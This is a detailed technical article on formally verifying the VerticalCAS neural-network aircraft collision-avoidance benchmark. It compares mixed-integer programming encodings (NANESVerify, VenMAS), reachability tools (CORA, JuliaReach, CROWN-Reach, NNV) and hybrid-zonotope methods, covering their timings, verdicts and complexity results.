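Take a single ReLU. Write x for its weighted sum, y for its output, and suppose that x is known to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l negative and u positive. With one switch δ, which is 0 or 1, four constraints capture the unit exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x. When δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. In each case, the limits u and l are large enough that the unneeded constraint has no effect. This use of large constants is known as the *big-M method*.

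For example, suppose the unit computes x = 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The smallest possible x is −2 and the largest is 5, so l = −2 and u = 5.

| Inputs | x | With δ = 1 | With δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 2.5 | y ≥ 2.5 and y ≤ 2.5, so y = 2.5 | y ≥ 2.5 and y ≤ 0: impossible |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | −1 | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1: impossible | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so y = 0 |

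Only one setting of the switch is possible for each input, and it gives the output that the ReLU would compute. (At x = 0 both settings work, and both give y = 0.)

One of the VerticalCAS networks has 100 hidden units, so its switches have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try one by one. The usual technique, *branch and bound*, starts by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem quick to solve. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, the original has none either. Otherwise the solver picks a switch with a fractional value, splits the problem into a case with 0 and a case with 1, and repeats the process on each. It finishes in reasonable time only if most cases can be ruled out after a few splits.

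How early the solver can discard branches depends largely on l and u. In the second row of the table, the relaxed constraints allow y to be anything from 0 to 0.71, although the correct value is 0. Limits of −1000 and 1000 would also be valid, but they would allow y to be as high as 499.5, and the relaxed problem would rule out almost nothing. If the limits are tight enough that u is negative, the unit is always off and needs no switch.

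NANESVerify, the tool Akintunde and colleagues built in 2020, computes limits for every unit before it calls the solver. Plain interval arithmetic gives loose limits because it treats every quantity as independent. If a lies between 0 and 1, it puts a − a between −1 and 1, although a − a is always 0. NANESVerify instead carries linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, so terms like these cancel.

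### From one unit to one second of flight

A whole network is a chain of such units. The weighted sums are already linear, and the 100 units add 400 inequalities and 100 switches, so the program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

Nine more switches, which must add up to 1, select one of the nine networks. Constraints of the form "if this switch is 1, then the outputs are those of this network" link each switch to its network. Solvers accept such *indicator constraints* directly, or a modeller can rewrite them with large constants as above.

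The choice of the highest score is piecewise linear too. One standard way to write it uses nine more switches, which again add up to 1. If the switch for CL1500 is 1, the score for CL1500 must be at least as high as each of the other eight. When two scores tie for highest, either switch can be 1, so the program covers both advisories.

The aircraft's motion is the easy part. Once the advisory and the pilot's choice have fixed the acceleration, the new altitude, climb rate and τ follow from linear equations. Further switches decide whether the pilot already complies and so keeps the current climb rate. (In the 2020 paper, unlike in the competition, this does not depend on whether the advisory is new.)

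Together, these constraints link the state at one second to the state at the next for a given choice by the pilot. Akintunde and colleagues prove that two states satisfy the constraints if and only if the closed loop goes from the first to the second under that choice. The encoding uses no over-approximation, unlike reachable-set methods that enlarge the set at each step.

### The violation as a set of constraints

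To check the condition at step 3 for a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, the program contains three copies of the one-second constraints, chained together, plus a beginning and an end:

- −133 ≤ h(0) ≤ −129, with ḣ₀(0) = −22.5, τ(0) = 25 and COC as the previous advisory;
- −100 ≤ h(3) ≤ 100.

The solver treats the starting altitude as another unknown, so a finite program can cover infinitely many starting states.

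The second line negates the safety condition. "On every path" becomes "on at least one path", and "above 100 or below −100" becomes "at most 100 and at least −100". Negation also turns strict inequalities into non-strict ones. MILP solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so Akintunde and colleagues allow only strict ones in the property, which ensures that the solver receives only non-strict ones. A separation of exactly 100 ft therefore counts as unsafe.

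A solution contains a starting altitude, the pilot's choices, and the state at every second, so it is a complete counterexample. If no solution exists, the condition holds for the whole segment and every path. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure returns "false" if and only if the system violates the property, so it is sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

### One large program or many smaller ones

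There are two ways to encode the pilot's choice of acceleration as constraints. The *monolithic* encoding adds three switches per second, one for each acceleration, which the solver sets. This gives a single program for each step. The program stays fairly small because one path is enough to show a violation, so it needs only one state per second. At step 6 it has 22,116 constraints and 17,951 variables.

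The *compositional* encoding writes a separate program for each sequence of choices, giving 3^k programs at step k. Each program fixes what the pilot does in every second but leaves the starting altitude open. If any program has a solution, there is a violation and the search can stop. Proving safety requires showing that none of them has a solution. Since the programs are independent, NANESVerify can solve them one after another or in parallel processes.

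The individual programs are not much smaller than the monolithic one. The largest at step 6 has 21,198 constraints, only 4% fewer. Any gain in speed probably comes from removing the pilot's switches, which loosen the relaxed problem by letting the solver mix accelerations.

### The 2020 experiment

Akintunde and colleagues ran all three variants on an ordinary desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7-6700 processor and 16 GB of memory. They used the commercial solver Gurobi, and the parallel variant used eight worker processes. They checked steps 1 to 6 separately for each of the four climb rates, with a two-hour limit per check. The table gives the times in seconds for the gentlest and the steepest descent, with bold marking a violation.

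| Step | Programs | −19.5 ft/s, parallel | −19.5, sequential | −19.5, monolithic | −28.5 ft/s, parallel | −28.5, sequential | −28.5, monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.90 | 5.39 | 4.40 | **1.43** | **0.62** | **3.32** |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 | **1.82** | **0.96** | **13.6** |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 | 110 | over 2 h | **2.57** | **1.42** | **30.0** |
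| 5 | 243 | 146 | 434 | over 2 h | **3.83** | **2.24** | **751** |
| 6 | 729 | 797 | 2174 | over 2 h | 569 | 1859 | over 2 h |

Finding a violation took much less time than proving safety. At step 5, the sequential variant needed about two seconds to find a violation at −28.5 ft/s and over seven minutes to prove safety at −19.5 ft/s. Akintunde and colleagues explain that the first program it tried in the unsafe case had a solution. This also made it faster than the parallel variant on unsafe cases. On safe cases, no program has a solution, so the sequential variant could not stop early, and at step 6 the parallel variant was 2.7 times as fast.

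The monolithic encoding solved every unsafe case, though slowly, but timed out on every safe case from step 4 onwards, nine in all.

The violating run for −22.5 ft/s, with CL1500 and an acceleration of g/4 each second, ends at step 3 with a climb rate of 1.65 ft/s and τ = 22 s. The altitude printed for that state, −97.719 ft, does not quite fit the update equations, which give h(3) = h(0) + 67.5 − 36.225. Even the highest starting value, −129 ft, gives only −97.725 ft, and a stronger acceleration would increase the separation. The journal version by Akintunde and colleagues prints −97.725 ft for the same run. Neither paper explains the difference, which is less than 2 mm and does not affect the verdict.

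At step 10, the horizon the competition later adopted, the compositional encoding has 59,049 programs, 81 times as many as at step 6. If they took as long to solve on average as the programs at step 6, a proof for −19.5 ft/s would take about 18 hours in parallel or 49 hours in sequence. Both figures are probably too low, because the programs get larger with each step.

### The ranking reverses

In the journal version a year later, the monolithic encoding checked step 10 for −19.5 ft/s in 0.48 seconds. It checked step 6, which it had failed to finish within two hours in 2020, in 0.18 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues had developed the tool further for this version and renamed it VenMAS. They also used a somewhat faster processor and a newer version of Gurobi, but those cannot account for a speedup of at least 40,000 times.

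Akintunde and colleagues credit the tight limits that VenMAS places on the variables. It computes a range for every part of the state at every second and uses these ranges to keep the program small. The previous advisory is known to be COC at the start, so the program includes only the COC network. If the ranges then leave only one possible next advisory, the accelerations are known exactly and the next state has a narrow range, which helps narrow down the following advisory. The sizes in the 2020 paper suggest that NANESVerify did no such pruning. Each additional second added about 3,630 constraints to a compositional program, close to the 3,600 that the 900 hidden units of all nine networks require.

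The compositional encoding also became faster, taking about 170 seconds for step 10 at −19.5 ft/s, or 3 milliseconds per program. VenMAS now checks the range of h before creating a program. If the ownship must be between 112 and 116 ft above the intruder, for example, it cannot be in the band, so there is nothing to solve. At −19.5 ft/s this check rules out every case, so the worker processes have no programs to solve and the parallel variant is no faster than the sequential one. Unlike the monolithic encoding, however, the compositional encoding still requires VenMAS to go through all the sequences.

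The journal version also covers steeper descents, twelve climb rates in all, with a limit of one hour. Some of them are far harder at step 10:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Monolithic (s) | Sequential (s) | Parallel (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 0.48 | 170 | 172 |
| −37.5 | 2.66 | 179 | 181 |
| −39.0 | 67.8 | 987 | 563 |
| −40.0 | 1761 | 3184 | 2167 |
| −43.5 | over 1 h | over 1 h | over 1 h |

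Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the hard cases lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. The ranges are looser there, so VenMAS can't discard every sequence in advance and the solver has to split many more switches. At −43.5 ft/s, none of the three variants reached a verdict on step 10. The method is complete, so it would eventually reach one, but an engineer who can run it for only an hour is left with "unknown", as with an incomplete method.

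The monolithic encoding is not better in general. On the frozen-lake example, it took 3476 seconds to prove that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps, and it timed out at nine. The compositional encoding took 10 seconds for eight steps and under two minutes for ten.

The difference comes from how far apart the three possible next states are, because the monolithic encoding has to cover all three with one range. The aircraft's possible states are only about a foot apart after one second, so the range stays narrow. On the ice, the agent may slide to any of three tiles, and a range that covers all three also includes combinations that correspond to no tile. The compositional encoding handles one slide at a time, so it always represents the tile exactly.

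### How hard the problem is in theory

Akintunde and colleagues also classify checking that a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps as *coNP-complete*, which describes how the effort can grow in the worst case. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a starting state and a path from it into the band. The starting state never needs endlessly many digits, because any MILP that has a solution has one that can be written compactly.

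"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any problem in coNP. No known method for such problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is this hard even when k = 1, which Akintunde and colleagues derive from the Reluplex paper's earlier result about single networks. So most of the difficulty is already present in verifying a single evaluation of a network, even without multiple time steps or the pilot's choices.

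The full bounded logic can express more than safety, including claims that alternate "every" and "some", such as "whatever the pilot does in the first second, there is a choice in the next that leads out of the band". Akintunde and colleagues show that checking such formulas is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes a very long time. Their proof builds a system in which the network repeatedly selects a true-or-false variable and the environment sets it to both values in separate branches, so the tree of futures contains every combination. Formulas over this tree can express any logical statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", and deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

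Their upper bound is higher, at *coNEXPTIME*, which is roughly coNP with evidence that can be exponentially long. This bound comes from the size of the program, because when the negated formula requires something to hold on every path, the monolithic encoding needs a separate copy of the remaining steps for each of the pilot's choices. The number of copies triples with each second. The plain safety condition avoids this growth because its negation requires only one path. The exact complexity of the full logic, somewhere between the two bounds, is an open question.

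These results describe the worst case over all possible systems, and little about VerticalCAS in particular follows from them. In the experiments, the time for step 10 ranged from a quarter of a second to more than an hour on the same nine networks, depending only on how steeply the ownship was descending at the start.

### Rounding and tolerance

The proof that the method is sound and complete assumes exact real numbers, but the software uses double-precision arithmetic. Gurobi's default tolerance also allows each constraint to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶. In both papers, Akintunde and colleagues keep this default and rely on Gurobi to handle any other numerical problems.

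A tolerance makes constraints slightly easier to satisfy, so its most direct effect is a false alarm, like the three spurious combinations that Reluplex reported in the experiment with the car in the valley. The solver might accept an advisory whose score is a millionth below the highest. An engineer can catch such an error by recomputing the equations and networks step by step from the solver's starting state and pilot choices.

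A "safe" verdict comes with no run that can be replayed to check it. In principle, a rounding error could make the solver discard a case that contains a solution, or make the computed limits of a unit slightly too narrow and so exclude a real state. Neither paper describes an independent check of the proofs. The encoding is therefore exact, but the verdict also depends on the solver's arithmetic.

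This is unlikely to matter for most of the encounters. If the networks advise a climb throughout, the −19.5 ft/s descent leaves a margin of about 6 ft, millions of times the tolerance. But it could matter near the boundary. Suppose the ownship starts at −129 ft with a climb rate of −39 ft/s, one of the rates in the journal version, and the advice is always CL1500. A pilot who always pulls up at g/4 reaches 25.4 ft/s after eight seconds and stops accelerating. At step 9 the ownship is then exactly 100 ft above the intruder. Mathematically that is a violation, but on a computer a rounding error in the last digit could change the result. The journal version does not list the advisories for this descent, so the real networks may well leave a different gap. The monolithic encoding took 228 seconds to decide that case, longer than any other at step 9.

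### Two aircraft with advisories, and agents with memory

The intruder flies level in all these checks. In the same year as the first experiment, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues removed this restriction in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* by giving each aircraft its own VerticalCAS, in a system they call VCAS[2]. Its networks are larger, with seven hidden layers of 45 units, and take the intruder's climb rate as a fourth input. It also uses a different list of accelerations. Because of these differences, its verdicts do not apply to the benchmark.

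The property also changes. It now requires the pilot to have a strategy, that is, a way of choosing among the permitted accelerations that leads to a safe separation after k steps whatever the intruder does. The ownship no longer has to be safe whatever its pilot does. A weaker version of the property requires only that the intruder have no strategy to prevent a safe separation.

Each pilot has two possible accelerations, which gives four possible next states each second. The starting states lie inside the unsafe band, so the question is whether the ownship can leave it. The intruder starts around 30 ft below the ownship or around 10, 50 or 90 ft above it. The ownship descends at 5 ft/s and the intruder climbs at 5 ft/s. In the three cases where the intruder starts above, the aircraft are already moving apart.

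Both the monolithic and the compositional encodings into MILPs carry over, and the same two complexity bounds hold for the full logic. For plain safety, however, Akintunde and colleagues could not show that the problem stays in coNP when the number of aircraft is not fixed in advance.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to multiple agents, to agents whose networks keep a memory from one step to the next, and to some properties without a time limit. For a fixed number of steps, the method first computes ranges for all variables, step by step, which takes a fraction of a second and sometimes settles the question. If it does not, the method builds an MILP, using the ranges to remove every ReLU that is certain to be on or certain to be off.

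They report that this improves verification times by an order of magnitude over earlier methods. They tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags, by verifying that its tilt stays below a given angle after a given number of steps. In the first two steps, ranges alone are enough, and the new method is at least 50 times faster than the best earlier one. From step 4 to step 9, it is between about 1.3 and 3.3 times faster. At step 10, it takes between 396 and 553 seconds depending on the angle, compared with 1392 to 2241 for the best earlier method, which makes it 3.5 to 4 times faster. The gain at later steps is larger than tenfold only against an older method, which times out from step 6 onwards.

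Hosseini and colleagues also tested balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and steering a group of agents to a set of landmarks, but they did not test VerticalCAS. The gain on the VerticalCAS networks might be small anyway, since VenMAS already computes ranges before it calls the solver.

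## How do reachability tools check the same encounters, and what have they found?

An MILP solver searches all possible encounters at once for a violation. Reachability tools instead work forwards in time, using a technique called *set propagation*. They start from the initial set, compute every state the closed loop can be in one second later, and repeat this until the set reaches the unsafe altitude band or the ten steps are over.

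### One second of set propagation

Take the descent at −22.5 ft/s with the simplified pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration. The starting set is a segment of altitudes from −133 to −129 ft. Each second, the tool does four things:

1. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each of the nine scores, valid for every state in the set.
2. It compares the bounds to see which advisories can have the highest score somewhere in the set.
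3. It applies the acceleration that goes with the winning advisory and moves the set accordingly.
4. It tests whether the new set overlaps the band from −100 to 100 ft.

Suppose the bounds for the first second are as follows. The scores are invented, but the altitudes below come from the equations of motion.

| Advisory | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| CL1500 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| COC | 0.20 | 0.55 |
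| Each of the other seven | 0.05 | 0.60 |

CL1500 scores at least 0.70 and nothing else scores more than 0.60, so CL1500 is the advisory for the whole segment. The pilot pulls up at 7g/24, or 9.39 ft/s², which moves the segment to between −115.2 and −111.2 ft and slows the descent to 13.1 ft/s. The new segment lies outside the band, and the CL1500 network is used next. If CL1500 keeps scoring highest, the segment is between −106.8 and −102.8 ft after two seconds, between −107.8 and −103.8 ft after three, and then moves away from the intruder.

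With the worst-case pilot, who pulls up at only g/4, the segment after three seconds runs from −101.7 to −97.7 ft. Part of the segment is in the band, and the ownship can actually reach every altitude in the segment, so the violation is real.

The segment stays exactly 4 ft long in both cases. All its states share one climb rate, one τ and one previous advisory, so the pilot's acceleration is the same for all of them. It doesn't matter if the bounds on the scores are loose, as long as one advisory clearly scores best, because the scores affect the aircraft only by determining the advisory.

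Loose bounds cause more trouble in most of the other competition problems. In the quadrotor problem, the network's outputs are control signals that act directly on the aircraft, so loose bounds on them enlarge the next set of reachable states, which loosens the next bounds. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide as the required one in each direction. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, proved it for the full set in 58 minutes by splitting the set into 1,024 pieces.

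### Bounding the scores

Intervals are the simplest bounds, but they can overlap even when one advisory always scores higher. Let t run from −1 at one end of the segment to 1 at the other, and suppose that CL1500 scores 0.8 + 0.3t and COC scores 0.6 + 0.3t. Their intervals, 0.5 to 1.1 and 0.3 to 0.9, overlap even though CL1500 scores 0.2 higher at every altitude.

A *zonotope* avoids this by remembering t. It consists of a centre point plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Weighted sums keep this form exactly, so a tool can subtract one score from the other and see the constant lead of 0.2. Only the ReLUs that may be either on or off cause a loss. For the unit in the MILP example, whose input x lies between −2 and 5, the usual zonotope replaces the output by

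y = (5/7)·x + 5/7 + (5/7)·e

where e is a new factor between −1 and 1. At x = −1, this allows any output from −0.71 to 0.71, although the true output is 0. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for its networks. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, in which the factors may also be multiplied together, so that the set can have curved edges.

CROWN, the method behind CROWN-Reach, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the output to the inputs. This gives two linear functions of the inputs that always bound the score, one from below and one from above. The lower line's slope can be adjusted at each uncertain ReLU, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for slopes that give tighter bounds.

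NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses *star sets*, which resemble zonotopes except that their factors must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities make an exact calculation possible, because whenever a ReLU may be on or off, NNV can cut the star in two along the line where the ReLU's input is zero. However, the number of stars may double at each cut.

### When two advisories can both win

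If the bounds for two advisories overlap, either the bounds are too loose or the advice changes somewhere in the segment. A tool can cut the segment in half and compute new bounds for each half. Shorter segments have tighter bounds, so repeated halving eventually removes any overlap caused by loose bounds. If the advice changes from CL1500 to COC at −131 ft, though, the piece that contains −131 ft will have two possible advisories however short it is.

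The tool can also follow both advisories, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for their grid of cells. It makes two copies of the set and applies a different advisory to each. This is sound because every real state is in at least one copy, but the copies may also contain states that no encounter reaches.

If this happens in the first second of the −19.5 ft/s descent, again with the middle pilot, CL1500 has the best score everywhere, but the bounds are too loose to rule out COC.

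| | Copy that follows CL1500 | Copy that follows COC |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the first second (ft/s²) | 9.39 | 0 |
| h after step 1 (ft) | −118.2 to −114.2 | −113.5 to −109.5 |
| Climb rate after step 1 (ft/s) | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| h after step 2, if CL1500 follows (ft) | −112.8 to −108.8 | **−98.7 to −94.7** |

The COC copy is in the band at step 2, but no real aircraft is in that copy. A tool that cannot tighten its bounds must return "unknown", even though the encounter is safe.

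If a computed set lies wholly inside the band, it proves a violation as long as it contains at least one state that can actually be reached. A set that is only partly inside proves a violation if it is exact. If it isn't exact, the tool needs a concrete starting state that leads into the band, which is easiest to find by simulation.

CROWN-Reach takes the strictest approach to competing advisories. At each step, it bounds the scores and checks that only one advisory can be selected. Each of its proofs therefore also shows that all starting altitudes in the segment receive the same sequence of ten advisories.

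### Fitting the benchmark into general tools

The competition is designed for systems that move continuously, with one network that reads the state at regular intervals and outputs a control signal. Many of the tools' techniques deal with the motion between readings. For example, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach enclose the solutions of differential equations in *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error bound.

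VerticalCAS needs none of this, because its motion over one second is a short formula. What it does need is a way to switch among nine networks and turn nine scores into one advisory, and the tools lack that. Sasaki and colleagues state that neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports several controllers with discrete time steps, so both teams wrote a separate algorithm for this benchmark:

- CORA's version runs each of the four climb rates separately, once with the middle pilot and once with the worst-case pilot.
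- JuliaReach's version always takes the middle acceleration.
- CROWN-Reach also treats the climb rates separately and covers both pilots, with the uniqueness check described above.

A fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously rather than once per reading. It has no VerticalCAS result.

A success here is therefore only weak evidence about the general-purpose part of each tool. The custom code can also introduce mistakes, such as the possible unit error in JuliaReach's code.

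### The 2026 results

| Pilot | Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Verdict | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −19.5 | verified | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 |
| Middle | −22.5 | verified | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 |
| Middle | −25.5 | falsified | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| Middle | −28.5 | falsified | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| Worst case | −19.5 | verified | 0.118 | 0.269 | – |
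| Worst case | −22.5 | falsified | 0.061 | 0.204 | – |
| Worst case | −25.5 | falsified | 0.042 | 0.030 | – |
| Worst case | −28.5 | falsified | 0.032 | 0.040 | – |

Where more than one tool has a result, the results agree. The times come from one server, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists as having a 64-core AMD processor and 995 GB of memory. Sasaki and colleagues used the same hardware. Small differences between the times mean little. CORA and JuliaReach both took longest on the first case in their lists, which suggests that part of that time was startup.

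Falsification is quick because violations are easy to find. In four of the five falsified cases, every starting altitude leads into the band under constant CL1500 advice, so a single simulated run is enough to find a violation. In the fifth case, −22.5 ft/s with the worst-case pilot, only starting altitudes above about −131.3 ft lead to a violation, but these make up 57% of the segment.

The tools' agreement is only limited evidence that their implementations are correct, because the hand calculation, which assumed CL1500 at every step and never evaluated a network, also gives all eight verdicts in the table. A tool that passed the wrong climb rate to the networks could therefore report the right verdicts, as long as the networks still output climb advisories. To test the implementations properly, the organisers would need either a case whose verdict depends on a less obvious advisory or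 a comparison of the advisory sequences that the tools compute.

### Why these times do not compare with the MILP times

The reachability tools follow one choice of acceleration per second, whereas NANESVerify covered every choice. At step 10, that is one sequence instead of 59,049. Most of the times in the table are well under half a second, while NANESVerify took minutes for the same descents in 2020. A fair comparison for NANESVerify is VenMAS, which also covered every choice and took 0.48 seconds for step 10 at −19.5 ft/s on a desktop computer.

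The MILP tools check each step separately, so their published times are for one step, while a reachability run covers all ten. A reachability tool can also stop at the first violation.

Set propagation could cover all the pilot's choices without following each sequence separately. The three accelerations for CL1500 are 6, 7 and 8 times g/24. After five seconds of CL1500, the chosen multipliers add up to a whole number from 30 to 40, so the 243 sequences lead to only 11 climb rates. For each rate, the possible altitudes form one unbroken segment, because swapping two consecutive choices shifts the 4 ft segment by less than 3 ft, so the old and new segments overlap. A tool could therefore follow 11 segments with no loss of accuracy, as long as all of them received the same advice. None of the three tools does this in the competition.

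### Seven years of verdicts

NNV and VenMAS both attempted VerticalCAS when it first appeared in 2020. Only VenMAS checked every pilot choice, and it found the −19.5 ft/s descent safe and the other three unsafe. Later entrants all used the simplified pilots, so the competition's later results don't cover every pilot choice, although its text still requires safety "for all possible choices of acceleration by the pilot".

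In the 2023 edition, CORA gave the same eight verdicts as in the table above (Manzanas Lopez, 2023). The 2024 edition added two tools, CROWN-Reach and GoTube. Both ran the two simplified pilots and gave the same verdicts as CORA in all eight cases, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). JuliaReach ran the four middle-pilot cases and gave the same verdicts on those.

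GoTube is a statistical tool. It builds a tube around sampled runs that should contain all possible runs with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90% in the competition. A "verified" result from GoTube therefore has some chance of being wrong, whereas one from the other tools is presented as a proof. GoTube took between 2.2 and 3.8 seconds per case, about ten times as long as CROWN-Reach on the safe cases, so its weaker guarantee did not save time on this problem. The 2025 competition did not include GoTube.

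NNV's 2025 results again match the table, with three cases safe and five unsafe. The report confusingly says that NNV "successfully verifies the NMAC safety property" in each case before it lists the five unsafe ones. This evidently means that NNV reached a verdict each time. The runs took 3.4 to 5.4 seconds, and the unsafe cases were hardly faster than the safe ones, which fits the report's remark that NNV computed the whole horizon every time. NNV does not appear in the 2026 edition.

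No verdict has changed or conflicted in these results. CORA has reported the same eight verdicts in four successive editions, and CROWN-Reach in three. The only apparent disagreement, over −22.5 ft/s, comes from the difference between the two simplified pilots.

The benchmark has not become harder in that time either. Every tool with a result here decides every case it attempts, so the benchmark stopped being useful for comparing tools some time ago.

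### The whole loop as one set

*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, which keeps all the pilot's choices. It represents one second of the closed loop, including the networks, the choice of advisory and the aircraft's motion, as a single geometric object.

The object is a *hybrid zonotope*. Like an ordinary zonotope, it has a centre and vectors with factors between −1 and 1. In addition, it has vectors whose factors can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the factors together. In symbols, it is the set of all points

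c + G_c·ξ_c + G_b·ξ_b, subject to A_c·ξ_c + A_b·ξ_b = b

where ξ_c holds the continuous factors and ξ_b the two-valued ones. Each setting of the two-valued factors selects one convex piece, so a hybrid zonotope with n such factors can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces in a compact form.

This suits a ReLU well. If the input lies between −2 and 5, the unit's graph is two line segments, one from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (5, 5). A two-valued factor selects the segment, so no approximation is needed. Siefert and colleagues use *functional decomposition* to break the whole calculation into small steps like this one. They represent each step by the set of its possible inputs and outputs, and join the sets by requiring that the output of one step equal the input of the next.

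The final set contains all pairs of a present state and a state that can follow it one second later. To advance the encounter by one second, the method selects the pairs whose present state is in the current set and collects the states that follow, using the same set of pairs every second. The description of the reachable set grows by a fixed amount each time, even though the number of pieces in the set may multiply.

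Checking whether such a set overlaps the unsafe band means looking for factors that satisfy linear equations, where some of the factors can take only two values. This is a mixed-integer feasibility problem, so the method is mathematically closer to VenMAS than to CORA. Unlike VenMAS, it produces the reachable set itself, which an engineer can plot or use as a new starting point.

### Why five of the nine networks can go

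Encoding all nine networks would make the set of pairs unnecessarily large. Siefert and colleagues first show that only four of them can ever run in the part of the state space that matters. They consider an ownship between 100 and 400 ft above the intruder, with a climb rate between −100 and 100 ft/s and τ from 25 down to 15 s. The last range covers the benchmark's ten steps. Then they ask which advisories the networks can give anywhere in this region:

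| Possible previous advisories | Possible next advisories |
|---|---|
| COC | COC, CL1500 |
| COC, CL1500 | COC, CL1500, SCL1500 |
| COC, CL1500, SCL1500 | COC, CL1500, SCL1500, SCL2500 |
| COC, CL1500, SCL1500, SCL2500 | the same four |

The last row adds no new advisories, so an encounter that starts with COC and stays in the region can only produce these four. It never uses the networks for "do not climb", "do not descend" or the three descend advisories.

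This result covers a region far larger than the benchmark's four segments and shows that the networks never advise an ownship in that region to descend towards the intruder. It does not confirm the hand calculation's assumption that the advice stays at CL1500, because it does not rule out a return to COC.

But the model has a flaw caused by the misprint in the benchmark text. Siefert and colleagues list the climb rate that complies with CL1500 as 1500 or more, without a unit, and conclude that no rate between −100 and 100 complies with any climb or descend advisory. The correct threshold is 25 ft/s, well inside that range, so their pilot never stops accelerating in a climb.

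This does not change the verdict they report, because an ownship starting from any of the three unsafe climb rates can enter the band within three seconds, long before it climbs at 25 ft/s. But a proof of safety using the same model would not apply to the later steps of the real benchmark.

Building the set of pairs with the four networks took 2.8 seconds. The set has 2,339 continuous factors, 842 two-valued factors and 2,049 equations. Propagating the reachable sets and finding the violation took another 0.8 seconds, on a desktop computer with a 3.0 GHz Intel i7 processor. Siefert and colleagues do not report separate results for the four climb rates. Their single result confirms that the benchmark contains a violation, which VenMAS had found three years earlier, but does not show how long a proof for −19.5 ft/s would take.

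Their pendulum experiment better shows how much longer an exact method can take. For a small starting set, the hybrid-zonotope method took 312 seconds and CORA took half a second. For a larger one, the hybrid-zonotope method took 40 minutes, but it was the only one of five tools that completed the calculation without the set growing out of control. The others might have succeeded if the starting set had been split into smaller pieces, as NNV did with 160 pieces. The hybrid-zonotope method spent more than 96% of its time simplifying the sets, which it did every three steps to keep their descriptions from becoming too large.

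### Did CORA and JuliaReach only simulate?

Siefert and colleagues contrast their method with the tools in the 2022 and 2023 competitions. They write that only NNV used reachability on VerticalCAS, while CORA and JuliaReach have custom simulation algorithms that can falsify it.

For CORA, the 2023 competition report shows that this is half right. Manzanas Lopez lists the time for simulation and the time to compute and verify the reachable set separately:

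| Pilot | Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Simulation (s) | Reachable set (s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −19.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | verified |
| Middle | −22.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | verified |
| Middle | −25.5 | 0.07 | – | falsified |
| Middle | −28.5 | 0.05 | – | falsified |
| Worst case | −19.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | verified |
| Worst case | −22.5 | 0.04 | – | falsified |
| Worst case | −25.5 | 0.03 | – | falsified |
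| Worst case | −28.5 | 0.03 | – | falsified |

CORA found violations by simulation alone, but in the three safe cases it also computed a reachable set. The empty entries indicate that the custom algorithm skips CORA's usual recomputation of the violating run. Skipping this step matters little here because the simulated aircraft is typically a foot or more inside the band, and rounding errors over ten additions are many orders of magnitude smaller.

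There is less evidence on JuliaReach, and it comes from the later competition reports, from 2024 to 2026. They describe its VerticalCAS code in one sentence, as a custom algorithm that always chooses the central acceleration. But they also list −19.5 and −22.5 ft/s as verified, which simulation alone could not justify. Unless those results are mislabelled, JuliaReach must have propagated sets in those cases. CROWN-Reach, which entered the competition after Siefert and colleagues wrote, uses random simulation to find violations and reachable sets to prove safety, as CORA does.

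## Can a check cover all encounters rather than a few starting states?

The benchmark's four starting segments cover a tiny part of the encounters VerticalCAS could meet. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer tried to cover every encounter with a level intruder within the networks' input range. Each encounter starts at τ = 40 s with COC as the previous advisory, and the relative altitude and climb rate can take any value in that range. They checked whether any of these encounters can end in an NMAC when τ reaches zero.

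They did this twice, first for networks with 20 units per layer, the design the benchmark later adopted, and then for the networks with 25 units per layer.

### Cells

Different parts of such a large starting set receive different advice, so a tool cannot move the set forward in time as one piece. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small boxes, or *cells*, each covering a range of altitudes and climb rates for a given τ and previous advisory. The analysis has two stages.

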